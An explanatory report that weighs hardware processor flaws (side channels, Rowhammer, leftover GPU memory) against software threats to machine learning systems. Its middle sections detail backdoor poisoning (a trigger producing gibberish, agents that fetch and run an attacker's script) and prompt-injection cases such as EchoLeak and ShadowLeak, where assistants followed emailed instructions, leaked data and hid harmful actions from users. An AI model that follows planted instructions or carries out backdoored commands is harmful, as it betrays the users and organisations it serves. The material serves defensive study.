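# Hardware-level processor vulnerabilities as threats to machine learning systems

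## How machine learning uses processors, and what counts as a hardware flaw

A hardware flaw is a weakness in the design or physics of a processor or its memory that breaks a guarantee software relies on. Companies train and serve machine learning models on central processing units (CPUs), graphics processing units (GPUs) and other accelerators, which are chips specialised for the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. Data centres rent much of this hardware to many customers at once. A flaw that lets one program read another's data can leak a user's prompt or a company's model, and one that lets a program change another's data can make a model give wrong answers without any error being logged.

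Experts disagree about how much priority hardware flaws deserve, because attackers can also exploit software. Two of the best-known software attacks are data poisoning (planting training data that makes the resulting model misbehave) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text a model reads so that it follows them instead of the user's). Some rank hardware flaws alongside these threats, some rank them well below, and others think the ranking depends on the attacker and the attacker's goal. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of where the machine holds valuable data and who else can run code near it.

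### One request through the machine

Suppose a user sends a question to a hosted language model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties: the model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model; the data owner, here the user; and the service provider, typically a cloud company, which runs the machines. The user wants to keep the prompt and answer private, the model owner wants to keep the model private, and neither necessarily trusts the provider.

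The question crosses the internet under TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure web pages. TLS usually ends at the provider's server, and the text is then readable in CPU memory. Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, describe how the CPU handles the web request, schedules it alongside others, and tokenizes the text, cutting it into fragments and replacing each one with an integer that the model can process. At this stage, CPU memory holds the prompt, the server's TLS keys, and whatever credentials the server uses to reach storage, databases and other services.

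Chat and agent software resubmits the whole conversation at every turn, and mainstream serving programs must tokenize all of it again before they can look up which parts the GPU has already processed. A document that a user pasted in an hour ago is therefore exposed in CPU memory again with each new message. With long inputs and large batches, Chung and colleagues found that tokenization took up to roughly 80% of the wait for the first token.

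Tokenization usually runs on the CPU, but it does not have to. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) moves it to the GPU, where a tokenizer called GRAPHTOK processed 6.2 million tokens a second using about 0.5% of the chip's instruction slots. *Blink* (2026) removes the host CPU from the critical path entirely, moving its work to the GPU and to a network card with its own processor. But *Blink* also describes the host CPU as directing every step of generation in all mainstream serving software, so the conventional path is still the one to examine.

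The weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, reached the machine earlier. A careful model owner stores them encrypted and keeps the key elsewhere. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the serving program first sends a key management service a new public key and an attestation, a signed proof of which hardware and software the machine is running. The service checks the proof, encrypts the weights' key with the public key and sends back the encrypted key. The weights must still be unencrypted at some point, because the arithmetic needs direct access to weights, inputs and outputs. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is not yet practical at this scale, according to the paper describing the design. Every deployment therefore holds these secrets unencrypted somewhere and depends on the hardware to protect them there.

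While a language model runs, most of its data is in GPU memory. The CPU sends the GPU the numbers that represent the tokens and launches kernels, the small programs that run those numbers through the model's layers. GPU memory holds the weights, the intermediate values of the calculation, and the key-value (KV) cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so the GPU does not have to compute them again. The KV cache is computed directly from the conversation, so it needs the same protection as the prompt.

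Large models do not fit on one GPU. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB of memory, and NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB. Chung and colleagues ran such a model on four GPUs and on eight. The GPUs exchange partial results over NVLink (NVIDIA's direct connection, 900 GB/s on the H100) or, on machines without it, over the PCIe bus at 64 GB/s. These partial results depend on the prompt and the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude the security of these links from the scope of their design, a considerable omission for the biggest and most valuable models.

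The answer returns along the same path as the question. The CPU is involved at least once per token, for instance to select the token, check whether the answer has ended, or dispatch a call to an outside tool. It then turns the numbers back into text and encrypts the result for the user. At this stage, CPU memory holds the output and, when the model works as an agent, the credentials for the tools it calls.

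### Caches, memory rows and page tables

Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. According to *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), each streaming multiprocessor (a block of cores) in NVIDIA's GPUs has a private L1 cache, and all the blocks share a single L2 cache. On an RTX 3090, a read takes about 20 nanoseconds from L1, 100 from L2 and 300 from main GPU memory. A program can therefore time its own reads to tell whether its data was still in the cache. If another program sharing the cache pushed the data out, the delay reveals something about that program's activity.

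The memory behind the caches is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge. GPUs use two main kinds: GDDR, common in consumer cards and some servers, and HBM, which most data-centre AI accelerators use. Both arrange their cells in rows and group the rows into banks. To read any data, the memory controller activates a whole row and copies it into a buffer. In the GDDR6 memory that Lin and colleagues studied, a row holds 1 to 2 KB. The charge drains over time, so the controller refreshes every row at least once every 16 or 32 milliseconds. Many memories add an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that reveal errors. The common form in GPU memory corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two.

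Programs do not normally use physical memory addresses. The operating system keeps a page table for each program, which translates the program's own addresses into physical ones, and a program cannot reach memory that its table leaves out. GPUs have their own page tables. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU may access. Because page tables are stored in memory, changing the right bit in one may make a program's address point to memory that does not belong to that program.

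A hypervisor is software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. It gives each tenant (a customer or user sharing the computer with others) a separate operating system and adds a second stage of address translation. Containers are a lighter way to separate programs. The programs all run on one operating system kernel and, on a GPU machine, usually share one GPU driver, the software that controls the chip.

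### How tenants come to share a chip

In Kubernetes, the widely used system for placing containers on machines, containers do not share a GPU by default. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* explains that a typical request gives exclusive access to a whole GPU. The rest of the server can still be shared. Chung and colleagues describe clusters where a user asks for, say, four GPUs and eight CPU cores, while other users occupy the rest of the machine. A tenant with private GPUs can therefore share the CPU, where the prompts and keys are, with other tenants.

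GPUs are expensive to leave idle, and time-slicing lets several programs take turns on one. Vendors' descriptions of its protections seem to conflict. NVIDIA states that there is no memory or fault isolation between the programs, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* also rules out memory and compute isolation, whereas Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* says that software isolates address spaces and errors. The most likely explanation for the difference on memory is that each process has its own page table, so it cannot simply read another's data, but nothing reserves a region of physical memory or limits how much a process takes. Two tenants' data can then lie in the same DRAM bank, as Lin and colleagues assume for their attack. AWS recommends time-slicing for inference services that idle between requests.

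NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at once and divides the cores between them, but the programs share memory and the L2 cache. A fatal fault in one program also terminates all the others, so *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) judges MPS unsuitable for multi-user sharing.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is the strongest way to divide a single GPU, splitting the chip into as many as seven hardware partitions. NVIDIA says each partition has its own ports, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and memory address buses, and offers MIG on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. Google Cloud promises hardware isolation in *Running multi-instance GPUs*, but under limitations it calls the partitions "not recommended for untrusted workloads". Part of the reason may be that containers on different partitions still go through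 one driver, as Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) point out in *PAGE404*.

Cloud providers rent out fractions of a GPU, so unrelated customers can share one. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025) describes fractions as small as one-eighth of an NVIDIA L4, with 3 GB of memory, which suit small models. *Flex-MIG* (2025), a study of partitioned clusters, covers only small and medium models and excludes large language models because they already fill a GPU or need several. An attack that requires a shared GPU therefore mostly threatens smaller models, and a frontier model's operator has more reason to worry about the CPU, staff and the physical security of the building.

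### Four kinds of flaw

In speculative execution, a processor saves time by running instructions before establishing whether they are needed, and discards the results if they aren't. The discarded work can leave traces in caches and elsewhere, from which another program on the same hardware may be able to recover secrets. On Intel's blog, Scott Constable lists two underlying weaknesses: hardware may forward data before a security check has finished, and programs that should be separate share caches and branch predictors, the circuits that predict which branch a program will take.

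A side channel leaks information through timing, power, emissions or shared resources instead of through the intended output. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys the sources for neural networks, which include cache contention, memory traffic, power draw, radio emissions and the moment when a GPU switches between programs. Leftover data belongs in the same group because it also reveals information unintentionally. SecurityWeek describes the general pattern, in which a system releases memory without clearing it and the next user finds the contents. LeftoverLocals, a GPU memory vulnerability disclosed in 2024, is the best-known case for language models.

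Induced bit flips change data instead of revealing it. A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse, without any program writing the new value. The main method is Rowhammer, in which a program activates rows of memory rapidly and repeatedly until cells in a neighbouring row lose charge. Rowhammer is strictly a flaw in memory, but it is included here because processors compute on whatever their memory returns, and because Lin and colleagues have now used it to flip bits in a GPU's memory. Ageing or defective chips can also produce wrong values without an attacker. When software uses such a value and nothing reports an error, engineers call this silent data corruption.

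Physical attacks on protected hardware target the trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. The attacker opens the server and works on its wiring or chips to try to read protected memory or forge an attestation. A TEE is meant to give stronger protection than ordinary hardware, so actions that wouldn't show a flaw in a normal server count as breaking a TEE.

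MITRE maintains the standard catalogue of hardware weaknesses, and its *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025) overlaps substantially with the four kinds of flaw above. The list's eleven entries include leftover data, poor isolation of shared resources, two speculative-execution weaknesses, physical side channels, and poor protection against voltage and clock glitches. The list also includes open debugging interfaces, which fall outside the four kinds but matter for accelerators because a memory dump taken through one bypasses any isolation.

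### Where hardware ends and software begins

Even specialists find it hard to decide what counts as a hardware flaw. MITRE's team reviewed 4,112 candidate entries and excluded 3,034 as software, firmware or protocol problems. Another 350 affected a hardware device, but their root cause was unclear. The team could match only 478, about 11.5%, to a specific hardware weakness.

One workable test for a hardware flaw is whether the problem would remain if all the software were correct. By this test, a GPU driver that fails to check the length of an input has a software flaw. Attackers can use the bug to take over a machine, but the hardware worked as its designers promised. A software patch doesn't prove that the flaw was in the software, because vendors often work around hardware flaws in software.

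Timing leaks from software caching are not hardware flaws either, though they look like side channels. Serving programs save the KV cache of earlier prompts. When a new prompt begins with the same text, the GPU skips the computation for that part, and the first token arrives sooner. Chung and colleagues report that in long agent sessions, over 95% of a turn's input can come from this cache. If several customers share the cache, one of them can test a guess at another's prompt by submitting it and timing the first token. The leak results from a decision about whose results to reuse, so it would occur even on flawless hardware.

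*PAGE404* describes two leakage channels on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. Only one is a hardware flaw by the test above. It involves hardware counters that track how often the GPU reads each region of CPU memory. After 256 reads, by default, the driver moves the data to GPU memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all MIG partitions share one pool of counters, which runs out at roughly 360 to 380 pages. A tenant can therefore displace a neighbour's counters and detect the neighbour's activity from whether its own data moves. The other channel comes from software design, as a single driver serves every tenant and slows down when one of them keeps it busy. NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider the findings a security issue, calling the leakage coarse-grained and adding that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers answer that their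 attack does not need shared NVLink. Part of the disagreement is over what MIG guarantees, since the leakage is a flaw only if it breaks a guarantee.

### Where the attacker stands

A remote user can only send requests to the model and observe the replies, including how long they take. This is enough for prompt injection and timing attacks on software caches, but exploiting most hardware flaws requires running code on the machine.

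A co-located attacker runs ordinary, unprivileged code on the same machine or chip as the victim. Renting a cloud instance may be enough, provided the scheduler happens to put both parties together. Speculative-execution leaks, shared-cache side channels and Rowhammer mostly presuppose this position. (Mohammadi and colleagues use "remote" for any attack through software alone, which covers this attacker as well as the remote user.)

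The machine operator controls the host system or the hypervisor. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for proprietary models on other companies' servers, lists storage, network, data-centre and support staff among those who should not see the weights. An intruder who takes over the host is in the same position as a dishonest employee.

A person with physical access can attach probes or replace parts. Anyone who buys or finds a camera, drone or other device used in the field may have this access. In a data centre, those with access are staff, contractors, suppliers, or a state that can compel them.

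In a conventional deployment, the operator does not need a hardware flaw to read data in memory. Cohere's *Security Model* states that without confidential computing, meaning without a TEE, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory". Hardware flaws matter for protection against the operator only when a model owner or user relies on a TEE to keep that operator out.

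## The case for putting software threats first

An attacker usually needs access to a machine to exploit a flaw in its hardware. Data poisoning and prompt injection only require a model to process text the attacker wrote. People who rank these software attacks first add that language models are designed to learn from text and follow instructions in it, and that both attacks exploit this design. Developers can make the attacks harder, but they have no patch that removes the underlying weakness.

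### How data poisoning works

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers train a language model on text collected from the public web, where anyone can publish. To create a backdoor, an attacker publishes documents that pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with a behaviour they want. Training adjusts the weights to make the text in these documents more likely, as it does for other text, and the model learns the association. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so standard tests can miss the backdoor.

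Getting material into a training set can be cheap. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a method for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public image dataset, for about $60. For language models, though, researchers had long assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text. If that were 0.1%, an attacker would have to poison 260 million tokens in a training set of 260 billion, and more for larger models.

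Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

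According to Anthropic's account of the study, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of outputs for 300 prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

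With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

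Gibberish is a mild result, however, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or bypass its safety training. The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the experiments did not include the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the Pythia runs, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

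Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting a particular document into the training set, not the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

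The near-constant number also applies to backdoors, not to general sabotage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how random poison affects a model's performance on clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity is roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and C and a are fitted numbers that vary with model size and training time. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor researchers do. A plausible explanation for the difference is that training on clean text constantly corrects a general loss of quality but does little to remove a backdoor, because clean text rarely contains the trigger.

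### Whether a backdoor survives the rest of training

After pretraining, developers post-train a model before deploying it, typically with a combination of worked examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the experiment to include post-training. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script controlled by the attacker.

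The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might contain. They ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

| Model size (parameters) | Success with file-path trigger | Success with rare-string trigger |
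|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of command-line tasks that lacked the trigger. They also performed about as well as clean models, so a capability test would not have exposed them.

These results are much more worrying than gibberish, but the attack also used far more poison. By Hu and colleagues' document counts, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500 in a single training run with the rare-string trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number or the share of documents mattered. These results therefore do not justify applying the figure of 250 documents to agents. However, the attack succeeded more often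 on larger models in every configuration. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to test this.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests planted a backdoor that worked on over 90% of triggered prompts, but a later round of clean preference training deactivated it. The result may differ from Hu and colleagues' because of what the clean data covered. Both studies used preference data from the same collection, which concerns harmful requests. This backdoor controlled how the model responded to such requests, while Hu and colleagues' attack used shell commands, which have little to do with that data. If so, post-training removes a backdoor when it happens to cover the same behaviour, and a developer who doesn't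 know what the attacker planted cannot count on that.

### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection works on a finished model, whereas a poisoner has to wait for a developer to collect the poisoned documents and train a model on them. An application combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved material into one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give some parts of the sequence more authority than others, but nothing enforces the division the way a page table keeps one program out of another's memory. A sentence in a retrieved document can therefore act as an instruction.

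In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive through a third party's content, according to Cisco's summary of a taxonomy that one of its security directors co-wrote. Cisco lists data extraction, fraud and malware distribution among the uses of indirect injection. Indirect injection compares better with hardware attacks because it threatens other people's data as well as the developer's rules.

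Systems that look up documents before answering are especially exposed. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded over 90% of the time by planting five documents for each target question, without interfering with the model's training.

The security company Aim Security found the EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can search an organisation's emails and files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the attacker sent an email containing instructions, and Copilot retrieved the email and followed them. Copilot then collected data from elsewhere in the organisation and encoded it in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. The victim did not have to click on anything, and the attacker needed no account or privileges.

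Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, is subtitled as the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" here refers to the product, since there is no known victim.

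A similar attack, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's web address. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace on the victim's computer or in an employer's monitoring software. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. ShadowLeak was also a demonstration, with no public evidence of victims.

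Both attacks obtained data that a hardware attacker might seek in a server's memory. A co-located attacker would first have to get onto the right machine and then pick out the relevant data from what leaked. With EchoLeak, the attacker had to send an email, and the assistant searched for the data.

### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In one scenario, the attacker controlled a marketing email and tried to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. An attack generally counted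 only if the agent performed the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that concealed it.

Participants' attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded even against SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist injection. More capable models were only slightly more robust, so general progress will not necessarily solve the problem.

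Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because participants could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. But the rates also count exploratory attempts that nobody submitted for judging. Of the roughly 68,000 submitted attacks, about 13% succeeded.

Attackers can also succeed by persisting. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. A success rate of 0.5% means one success in every 200 attempts on average, which is little protection against someone who can send emails automatically. Some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several families of models, so an attacker would not always need a new strategy for each target.

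Developers have since replaced many of these models, and the rates are weak evidence about the newest ones. Gray Swan now repeats the contest with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds through August 2026, along with a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agents. The bounty should represent deployed products better because it covers the software around the model as well as the model.

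Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence, easily bypassed defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, assumes in its guide that attackers will continue to get through. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the guide's advice to developers: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." OWASP recommends limiting what the model may do and where its outputs may go, so that a successful injection breaks nothing important.

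To defend against backdoors, Hu and colleagues similarly suggest isolating the agent, giving it few permissions, and checking risky commands before they run. These measures limit the damage from both attacks, which somewhat weakens the argument that software threats should come first because they have no complete fix. But the measures are imperfect, since an email assistant must be able to read private messages to be useful.

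### What the threat catalogues cover

OWASP's list is the clearest institutional support for putting software first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. Data and model poisoning is fifth, down from fourth in the last edition. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* lists all ten categories, and none is named for hardware. A processor leak could still cause a listed outcome, such as sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second.

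The 2026 ranking was the first to use incident data. According to Invicti, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote determined three-quarters of each score and the incidents one-quarter. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. Misinformation, which practitioners placed near the bottom, ranked near the top in the incident data.

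OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, and EchoLeak fits it, since Microsoft fixed the flaw without any known exploitation. But the count would also be low if attackers had found injection less useful than practitioners fear. Prompt injection's position on the list therefore rests mainly on expert judgement, supported by contests and demonstrations like those above.

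MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A copy of its data maintained by MISP, a project for sharing threat information, lists hardware, data, software and models as parts of the machine learning supply chain that an attacker may compromise to gain initial access. That description fits hardware that someone has tampered with better than a design flaw in a genuine chip.

ATLAS is also growing mainly in areas other than hardware. MITRE (2026) reports that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and expanded ATLAS's coverage of agents and language models. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release.

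The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the taxonomy that Cisco summarises, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Its keywords include data poisoning, evasion (inputs designed to make a model err), privacy breach and abuse, and none refers to hardware. However, some of these terms describe what the attacker achieves rather than how, so stealing private data through a side channel is also a privacy breach.

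Those who consider hardware threats important reply that catalogues record the threats people commonly see, not those that would do the most harm. The catalogues also include few hardware threats partly because of their scope. OWASP's list is for people who build applications on language models, and they seldom choose or control the processors. MITRE lists hardware weaknesses in a separate catalogue, so their near-absence from ATLAS doesn't mean that MITRE considers them minor.

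According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS has graded techniques since September 2025 by the evidence for their use, beginning with "Feasible" for those shown to work in research. The grade measures how well established an attack is, so a technique that could expose a company's entire model can have the same grade as one that produces a rude reply. Incident databases also miss leaks that leave no log entry, because victims cannot report them.

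OWASP accepts part of this reply when it ranks prompt injection far higher than its incident count alone would place it. Someone could argue that hardware risk is similarly underreported. Both claims need independent evidence, because a threat with few reported incidents may be either hidden or small. For prompt injection, that evidence includes thousands of successful attacks on current types of agents and working exploits against Copilot and ChatGPT. A comparable case for hardware would have to show what an attacker could gain through the processor and how much worse the loss would be.

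## The case for hardware, and the case for ranking by attacker

People who treat hardware flaws as a first-order threat point out that software defences rely on their memory being private and unaltered. A hardware flaw can therefore let an attacker past access controls, encryption and the sandboxes that confine AI agents, even if those programs have no bugs. The same is true of the permission limits that OWASP recommends against prompt injection.

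### The foundation argument

Gururaj Saileshwar, who co-wrote the Rowhammer study *GPUHammer*, says in the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* that people have traditionally thought of security "at the software layer", but that researchers are increasingly finding physical effects in hardware that attackers can exploit. He says work on GPU security is "just beginning" and expects it to reveal more problems.

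In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) make a similar argument against assuming that open models are safe because anyone can inspect them. An open model still runs on a GPU whose hardware and software are largely closed, so inspecting the model cannot show whether the machine keeps its data private. They trace the problem to the GPU's origins in graphics, where speed mattered most and leaks rarely had serious consequences. Designs changed quickly and specifications stayed vague. When they wrote, Sorensen and Khlaaf knew of no common security specification for how GPUs must handle sensitive data, and no portable test for simple memory leaks.

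Many model owners do not control the hardware their models run on. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a company that rents accelerators in someone else's data centre. The company controls its virtual machine and serving software, but not the connections between chips, the neighbouring machines or the building. Its model's weights stay unchanged in GPU memory through millions of requests, so an attacker who copies some of them can return for the rest.

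Hardware flaws are also harder to repair than software flaws, because a vendor can't send out new circuits for chips already in use. For GPUHammer, NVIDIA suggested turning on ECC, which the researchers found could slow machine learning by up to 10%. They also warned that attacks causing more bit flips might overwhelm it. Some flaws have better remedies. For LeftoverLocals, Qualcomm issued a firmware patch for some devices, and Apple confirmed fixes in two newer processor families, but a MacBook from the previous generation still leaked when the LeftoverLocals researchers retested it.

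The accelerator market is also concentrated. Jain and colleagues put NVIDIA's share at about 92%. An attacker who can exploit a common GPU may be able to use the same technique against many companies, even if their software has little in common.

Finally, the victim may never find out about the theft. Sorensen and Khlaaf's attack reads memory that another program has finished with, and GPUs neither check for such reads nor log them. They conclude that a user has very few ways to detect the attack, either during it or afterwards.

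### Whether attackers can reach the foundation

All of this shows that a hardware failure could be serious, but not that one is likely. Software also depends on the hypervisor, the GPU driver and the locks on the data centre, so dependence alone is not enough reason to rank hardware first. To rank a flaw, a defender also has to know who can reach it.

Sorensen and Khlaaf think cloud providers are unlikely to let customers share a GPU without strict partitioning, so many cloud systems may be safe from LeftoverLocals. They could not confirm this because providers disclose so little about their systems. On phones, they could run a spying app alongside its victim only in specific circumstances, and a malicious page could not carry out the attack through the web interfaces they examined. Saileshwar thinks the GPU users most at risk are cloud operators, not people with a computer at home or in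 an office.

Jain and colleagues describe attackers who do not need to share the victim's GPU. One controls a neighbouring machine, another a GPU on the same high-speed network, and a third attaches a probe to the server. But each needs something an ordinary customer may lack, such as a modified driver, a badly separated network or a way into the building. A dishonest operator or an intelligence agency is more likely to have these.

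NVIDIA's dominance also helps defenders in one respect, because a popular chip attracts researchers as well as attackers. LeftoverLocals did not affect NVIDIA's GPUs, and Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest this may be because researchers had already studied leaks on those chips. Even a flaw that every chip shares does not expose every machine at once, because the attacker has to get close to each one.

The foundation argument is therefore strongest for people who rely on hardware to keep out an attacker who is already nearby, and much weaker for a company whose likely attackers cannot run code on its machines. People who reject a single ranking start from this difference and ask who is attacking and what they want.

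### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

The American research organisation RAND developed the best-known version of this approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report covers only attackers who want to steal the weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and no one can take the copy back.

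RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier AI companies. It then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. The vectors range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to an armed break-in. RAND generally included a vector if it found evidence of real use. It also included some vectors that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts said they knew of from cases without public evidence.

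Hardware appears in several places on RAND's list of 38 attack vectors. RAND cites LeftoverLocals as an example of a vulnerability in the machine learning stack. Side-channel attacks have their own entry, as does breaking into physically protected hardware, for instance by disturbing a chip's clock or voltage. Attackers might also tamper with GPUs in the supply chain. None of the vectors is named for Rowhammer.

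Many of the experts thought that a side channel could not leak a whole model, because weights are so large and side channels so slow. RAND still takes side channels seriously because they can reveal the key that decrypts the weights. At one byte per second, a side channel would take more than 4,000 years to leak the 140 GB model described earlier, but only 32 seconds to leak a 256-bit key. The attacker would still need the encrypted file. RAND cites research in which equipment costing $3,000 recovered decryption keys from outside a room.

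For each vector, the experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation was to succeed for each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND then defined a security level to match each class, generally placing a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it defends against. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

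| Level | Attackers it should stop | Hardware-related measures introduced at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Standard CPU protections against exploits |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Tracking of all network devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights; careful choice of hardware suppliers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; protection against the simplest attacks on emissions |
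| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Advanced side-channel defences; formal verification of key hardware |

SL3 covers attackers as capable as well-known criminal groups, yet it requires neither confidential computing nor defences against side channels. This suggests that the experts considered other routes more pressing for attackers less capable than a state. RAND also recommends putting mature versions of one level's controls in place before investing in the next. A company following this advice would fix its passwords, software updates and insider access before paying for side-channel defences, unless it expected to need a high level soon. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce restrictions at the most critical points, rather than software alone.

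However, this ordering does not show how hardware attacks compare with poisoning or prompt injection. RAND left out poisoning, along with prompt injection that does not lead to code execution, because neither is likely to help someone steal weights. A company worried about a backdoor or the theft of customers' prompts would need a different list.

### Work built on the levels

Since 2024, researchers have extended the levels to other assets and goals. *AI Integrity* (2026) applies SL4 and SL5 to tampering and backdoors, and recommends that NIST develop voluntary standards on that basis. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how behind a model, with 44 attack vectors and five levels. Someone can reveal a valuable technique in a brief conversation or read it off a screen, so protecting a processor's memory helps less with these secrets than with weights.

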